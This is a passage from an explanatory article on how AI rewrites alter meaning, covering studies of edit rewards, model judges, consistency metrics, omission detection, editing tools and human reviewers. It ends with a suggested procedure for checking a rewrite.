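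More than two in five of the model's edits still had no match in the human correction, and it missed nearly two thirds of the errors. The reward also doesn't account for how much a needless change alters the meaning, so replacing one character with a harmless synonym gets the same penalty as a one-character replacement that makes a doubtful claim certain.

With the reward that worked best for Zhu and colleagues, a working repair earned 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, and one that failed the tests earned −0.2. This penalized models for returning the broken function unchanged, since it always fails the tests. A working repair with an excess edit distance of 0.3 also earned −0.2, so a large enough rewrite scored no better than no repair at all.

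### When the request conflicts with the text

Requests to fix grammar or bugs have correct answers that leave most of the text alone, but many other requests don't. For example, if someone asks a model to make a very rude argument more civil, it may be impossible to change the tone without changing some of the content.

*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) tests a new method on arguments from online discussions and compares it with the method from *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024). The earlier method rewrites the whole argument and balances a reward for appropriateness against a reward for similarity to the original. The next table shows how often each model made an inappropriate argument appropriate, as judged by a classifier,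 and how similar the result was to the original, as measured by BERTScore. The first four rows use Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and the rest use Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model and reward | Made appropriate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no reward | 32.9% | 0.619 |
| Alpaca, appropriateness only | 72.0% | 0.191 |
| Alpaca, both equally | 55.1% | 0.436 |
| Alpaca, mostly similarity | 28.9% | 0.829 |
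| Llama, no reward | 40.4% | 0.707 |
| Llama, appropriateness only | 89.8% | 0.326 |
| Llama, new method | 42.2% | 0.742 |

With Alpaca, every improvement in either similarity or task performance made the other worse. When training gave more weight to similarity, the model did the requested task less often than it had before any of this training.

The new method rewards individual edits. The model returns a list of suggestions, each pairing a piece of the text with its replacement, which the author can accept or reject one at a time. Three classifiers check whether each suggestion keeps the sentence similar and fluent and follows a pattern of deletions and insertions typical of human editors. The reward combines the share of suggestions that pass all three checks with the appropriateness of the argument after those suggestions are applied. If no suggestion passes, the appropriateness part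 of the reward is zero, so the model can't get credit for leaving unchanged an argument that already scores fairly well.

Training improved Llama's results slightly on both measures in the table. It had a larger effect on the suggestions themselves, raising the share that passed all three checks from 54.3% to 66.9%. GPT-5, given the same prompt and no special training, reached 61.8%. These figures come from the same classifiers that supplied the reward, so they probably overstate the trained model's performance. Human raters scored the trained Llama's suggestions slightly above the untrained Llama's for similarity (4.41 against 4.29 out of 5), but only the difference in fluency was statistically significant. The similarity check relies on embeddings, which barely change when a sentence loses a "may" or a "not".

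Ziegenbein and colleagues then had the trained model edit its own output, for 11 rounds in all. The share of arguments judged appropriate rose by 24 percentage points. Nearly as many individual edits passed the similarity check in each round as at the start, but the argument as a whole moved steadily away from the original, and its BERTScore fell by 0.24. The researchers describe the result as appropriate in a generic way, but less faithful to what the author originally intended.

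Three native English speakers compared versions of 100 arguments for overall quality and ranked the 11-round version first 82% of the time. A reward based on such readers' preferences would therefore favour the version that had drifted furthest from what its author wrote.

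## Can automatic checkers or human reviewers catch the changes?

Instructions, output formats and training reduce unrequested changes but don't eliminate them, so someone still has to check the rewrite. Automatic checkers approve some rewrites that change a claim and mark down some that change only the wording. People miss many errors too. In one study, they accepted about three quarters of the false statements that a model suggested for an email. Both models and people did better when directed to particular claims.

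### The same altered sentence in two settings

In November 2026, Aliaksei Kaliutau tested whether a model judge gives the same verdict on a changed claim when the surrounding text also changes. For *Same Change, Different Meaning*, he altered a word or phrase in each of 80 short English passages. One passage said that a mineral contained "roughly 1.5 percent water", and he changed "roughly" to "exactly", which makes a correct statement wrong if the true figure is 1.49%. Other edits turned "some streams" into "all streams" or made a possibility sound certain.

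The judges saw each altered sentence in two settings, one where the rest of the passage stayed the same and one where the model Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything else. A judge should reject both versions, because both contain the same changed claim. Each request also included a version that differed from the source only in its heading, which the judge should accept, and one that contradicted the source, which it should reject.

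The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage. The totals fall short of 80 because some responses were unusable.

| Judge | Rest unchanged | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, judge has checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

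Judges wrongly approved altered sentences more often when the passage was also reworded. Among passages with a usable verdict in both settings, the increase ranged from 23.3 percentage points (GLM) to 60.0 (DeepSeek). No judge approved an altered sentence in its original surroundings but rejected it in the reworded passage.

Sometimes a judge noticed the change but applied too loose a standard and approved it anyway. One source contained the sentence "we often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the altered version when nothing else had changed, but approved the same sentence when the rest of the passage was reworded, explaining that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift does not alter overall meaning". This kind of failure seems to be less common than missing the change, since only 26 of the 166 explanations for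 false approvals in reworded passages contained both the old wording and the new.

With the checklist, the judge must check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency word and causal claim, and reject a text that changes any of them, even if the gist is the same. Using the checklist reduced false approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points. DeepSeek rejected the "always" passage when given the checklist, but it also cited a second change, in the scope of the last sentence.

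In a review of 24 reworded passages, 20 seemed to contain another change besides the planted one. The judges therefore had more reasons to reject the reworded passages, which makes their false approvals more serious errors. But a judge with the checklist could also have rejected a passage because of another change and missed the planted one.

We also don't know whether the checklist leads judges to reject good paraphrases, because the test didn't include any. GLM rejected 8 of 77 harmless heading changes with the checklist and 4 of 78 without it, a difference too small to settle the question. One annotator chose all the planted changes, one model did all the rewording, and none of the four judges is among the strongest models available, so the percentages may not apply to other judges or to ordinary rewrites.

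### One changed sentence in a long text

A judge that scores similarity can give a high score despite a serious change. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven models compare Wikipedia extracts with copies that differed in only one sentence and score each pair from 0 to 100. The researchers changed that sentence by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name.

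All seven models gave higher scores to longer texts, in which the altered sentence was a smaller part of the whole. For texts of 15 to 19 sentences with one sentence negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o gave only 16% a score that high.

A high score is defensible here, because nearly all of the text is the same. But a developer who used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and accepted every rewrite that scored at least 90 would accept almost all of these texts, even though each contradicts its source on one point.

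The scoring instructions also matter. Gemma 4's average score for texts with a negated sentence fell from 81 under the original instructions, which rewarded shared topics, to 64 under a version that reserved the top marks for complete equivalence. Aksoy and colleagues didn't test hedges or quantifiers such as "some". Negation lowered every model's scores more than the other two changes did, so removing a "may" would probably lower them even less than negation.

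### General measures against specialised ones

Laban and colleagues also tested whether a general-purpose measure could replace the specialised comparison programs they wrote for DELEGATE-52. They scored 9,851 edited documents with edit distance, word overlap, embeddings, BERTScore and model judges, and correlated these scores with those from their own programs.

Many damaged documents are easy to spot because they are much shorter than the original, so a separate analysis covered about 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, came closest to the specialised programs, but its correlation with them fell from 0.634 for all documents to 0.474 for this harder group. Squaring these correlations shows that the judge captured about 40% of the variation for all documents and 22% for the harder group. The often-repeated limit of 25% on this share applies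 only to the harder group. BERTScore did worst in that group, with a correlation of 0.284, probably because it processes only the first 512 tokens.

Edit distance and word overlap tended to score a document too low when its wording had changed but its content was preserved. Embeddings and model judges tended to score it too high when it looked similar to the original but contained a serious error. The translation metric COMET similarly gave a respectable score to a headline that had become a news story. However, if a judge detected an error that a specialised program failed to parse, the comparison would count against the judge.

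### Scores that fall when nothing is wrong

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, looked for the opposite error. They took 711 summaries of legal judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers, and had GPT-4o reword each one in seven ways meant to preserve the facts. They calculated six scores that estimate how well a source supports a summary. A reliable score should hardly change when the rewording is harmless.

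Paraphrasing legal summaries lowered their average AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.38 but barely changed their average MiniCheck score, which went from 0.84 to 0.85. When GPT-4o inserted an unrelated sentence from the source, the average AlignScore rose to 0.58, although an irrelevant sentence doesn't improve a summary. A developer who discarded everything with an AlignScore below 0.45 would discard an average-scoring paraphrase but keep an average-scoring summary with an unrelated sentence added.

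The six scores fell most on summaries that GPT-4o had reworded using "logically equivalent negations". MiniCheck's score on the legal summaries dropped from 0.84 to 0.40. Some of these rewrites did change the meaning, although Mujahid and colleagues treat the drops as a weakness of the scores. In one example they print, the source says that certain programs "learn from observations of fluid dynamics", and the rewrite says that they do not. MiniCheck was probably right to give low scores to sentences like that. Nobody checked the rewordings by hand, so the results for ordinary paraphrases are better evidence of false alarms than the results for negations.

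### What model judges fail to miss

Omissions are especially hard for a model judge to catch, because no word in the rewrite is wrong. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered a fact in correct notes of medical consultations, then asked judges to score the damaged and correct versions separately. A judge that guessed would score the damaged note lower half the time.

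Eight versions of the judge, all using the same GPT model, scored the damaged note lower in 79% to 94% of cases when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (counting ties as half).

Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it more likely to flag any note, complete or not. In one pair of prompts, the extra instruction raised the share of incomplete notes flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, and the share of complete notes flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%. Kaliutau's checklist could have had a similar side effect, so it is important to test it on good paraphrases too.

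Breaking the task into smaller questions worked better. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the consultation, then check whether each one appeared in the note. This method flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that carried out both steps flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones. Both methods missed most omissions, and they failed when a note that mentioned a fact twice lost one of the mentions.

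A medical note is harder to check than a paraphrase because it legitimately leaves out much of the conversation, whereas a paraphrase should keep everything. But omissions can be hard for models to find even when they have both texts. In AbsenceBench, an earlier benchmark that Fox and colleagues cite, models compared an original document with an edited copy and were far better at finding insertions than omissions.

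The eight judges also answered without step-by-step reasoning. A Gemini judge, whose reasoning can't be turned off, flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes with few false alarms. Its difference from the eight could be due to the model rather than the reasoning.

### What tracked changes can show

A word processor can compare two versions of a text word by word and mark the differences. This works well when an edit is small. The example below shows a model's changes to the sentence about the bus lane, with deleted words struck through and new ones in bold.

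> The new bus lane ~~may have~~ **has** slowed shop deliveries on Mill Street, but the council should keep it until spring.

The author can see at once that a possibility has become a fact. Now suppose the model makes the same change while paraphrasing the whole sentence:

> ~~The new bus lane may have slowed~~ Shop deliveries on Mill Street~~, but~~ **have slowed because of the new bus lane, though** the council should ~~keep~~ **retain** it until spring.

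The comparison strikes out seven words at the start of the sentence, and all but "may" reappear later in it. To notice that "may" is gone, the author has to look for each struck-out word among the new ones.

In a longer text, a comparison program's marks soon become useless. In Kaliutau's reworded passages, such a program could typically match only 19% of the words outside the altered sentence, so it would mark about four in five of them. If the author had asked for a grammar check, that many marks would at least show that the model had ignored the request, but they are expected after a paraphrase.

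Editing tools can avoid some of this by having the model suggest each change separately. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compares a chat window with an interface that attaches each comment to a particular passage. When people asked the chat for a local revision, it often changed nearby text that needed no correction, an effect the paper calls "splatter". The attached comments kept edits local, and one participant said the comments made them think about which changes to apply. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes an editor that shows the original text beside the marked changes, lets the author alter a suggestion before accepting it, and keeps every earlier version. With either tool, authors may still accept changes without reading them carefully.

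### Warning authors about new information

In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) present InkSync, an editor that goes further. They first surveyed 64 American office workers, engineers and writers, 80% of whom used chat models to edit documents. When a model returned a new version, most worked parts of it into their draft by hand, but 17% copied the whole version.

In InkSync, the model returns its edits in a search-and-replace format, and the author accepts or dismisses each one. Three further features deal with false information:

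1. The model labels any edit that adds new information, and the editor shows a warning.
2. The author can ask for search queries that would help to check the claim.
3. An audit view highlights everything the model contributed to the finished document, so that the author or a colleague can check it again.

The researchers examined 200 edits by hand and agreed with the model's label for 97.5% of them. A model can therefore be good at recognising that a statement is new even if it can't tell whether the statement is true.

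To test the warnings and search queries, 35 people adapted emails from a fictional travel agency to particular customers. The researchers secretly told the model to include subtle errors in about half of its suggestions. Participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate edits out of their emails without the warnings and queries, and 43.5% with them. When someone also audited the emails afterwards, the two stages together prevented or detected 73% of the errors.

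These are large improvements, but even in the best condition more than a quarter of the errors remained. If participants did the tasks in the order the paper lists them, everyone edited without the warnings first, so some of the gain may come from practice or growing suspicion. Participants also had only about five minutes per task and knew little about the destinations, which the researchers chose for that reason.

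The study measured whether people could catch false facts in text that was supposed to contain new material. An author checking a paraphrase instead needs to know whether it kept the original meaning. Deleting "may" adds no new topic, so a warning wouldn't obviously cover it. A search can't show how sure the author meant to sound, or whether the author would have made a claim that the model added, even if the claim is true.

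### How much human reviewers miss

Reviewers with professional knowledge can still miss most errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Unlike the model judges, the physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye specialists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or by revising a model's draft. Some revised the draft directly, and some told the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. The researchers also saw automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The study is too small to show how large these effects would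 be elsewhere, but it suggests that when a model is asked to repair a bad edit, the repair needs checking too.

Fluent text may make changes of meaning harder to catch. Aksoy and colleagues cite research on "semantic illusions", in which people overlook a change of meaning that fits its surroundings. In one experiment, listeners could at first miss that an object had replaced the main character of a story. A rewrite that turns "often" into "always" and adjusts the next sentence to match gives the reader even less reason to question the wording.

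An author's satisfaction isn't a dependable check either. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users felt their essays were less their own, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the other writers were with theirs. None of these studies measured how often authors notice that a rewrite of their own draft has lost a hedge or changed their position.

### A procedure for checking a rewrite

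The procedure below combines the methods that have some evidence behind them. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Save the original and ask for separate changes.** This keeps most of the text out of the model's hands and gives the author something specific to accept or reject. InkSync's results support it for catching false facts, when the editor also warns about new information. Its value for catching lost hedges is untested.

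2. **After a small edit, compare the versions word by word.** Look first at words such as "may", "some", "not" and "until", and at names and numbers. The comparison will mark every one that the model changed, but how reliably authors notice the marks is untested.

3. **After a full rewrite, list the source's claims and look for each one in the new text.** Write down the qualifications too. For the bus lane sentence, the list would say that the lane *may* have slowed deliveries and that the council should keep it *until spring*. Then work backwards, tracing each claim in the rewrite to the source, to find additions. Fox and colleagues found that listing facts first helped models to detect omissions in medical notes. Whether it helps people to check a paraphrase is untested.

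4. **Use a model judge as a second reader.** Give it both texts and a checklist like Kaliutau's, and ask it to quote each changed claim next to the original instead of giving an overall score. Read its explanation even if it approves the rewrite, because it may mention a change and dismiss it. The checklist worked on planted changes, but asking for paired quotations is untested, and so is the number of good paraphrases that the judge would reject.

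5. **For each difference, ask whether the author meant it before asking whether it is true.** Restore the original wording by hand if the answer is no. The eye specialists' experience favours direct editing over another request to the model, but the study wasn't about restoring an author's meaning.

6. **After several rounds, compare the latest version with the first one.** A comparison with the previous version can miss a claim that has become slightly firmer each time, as happened with the X-ray sentence about effusions. This step follows from the experiments on repeated editing, but nobody in those experiments tested it as a way for people to catch drift.
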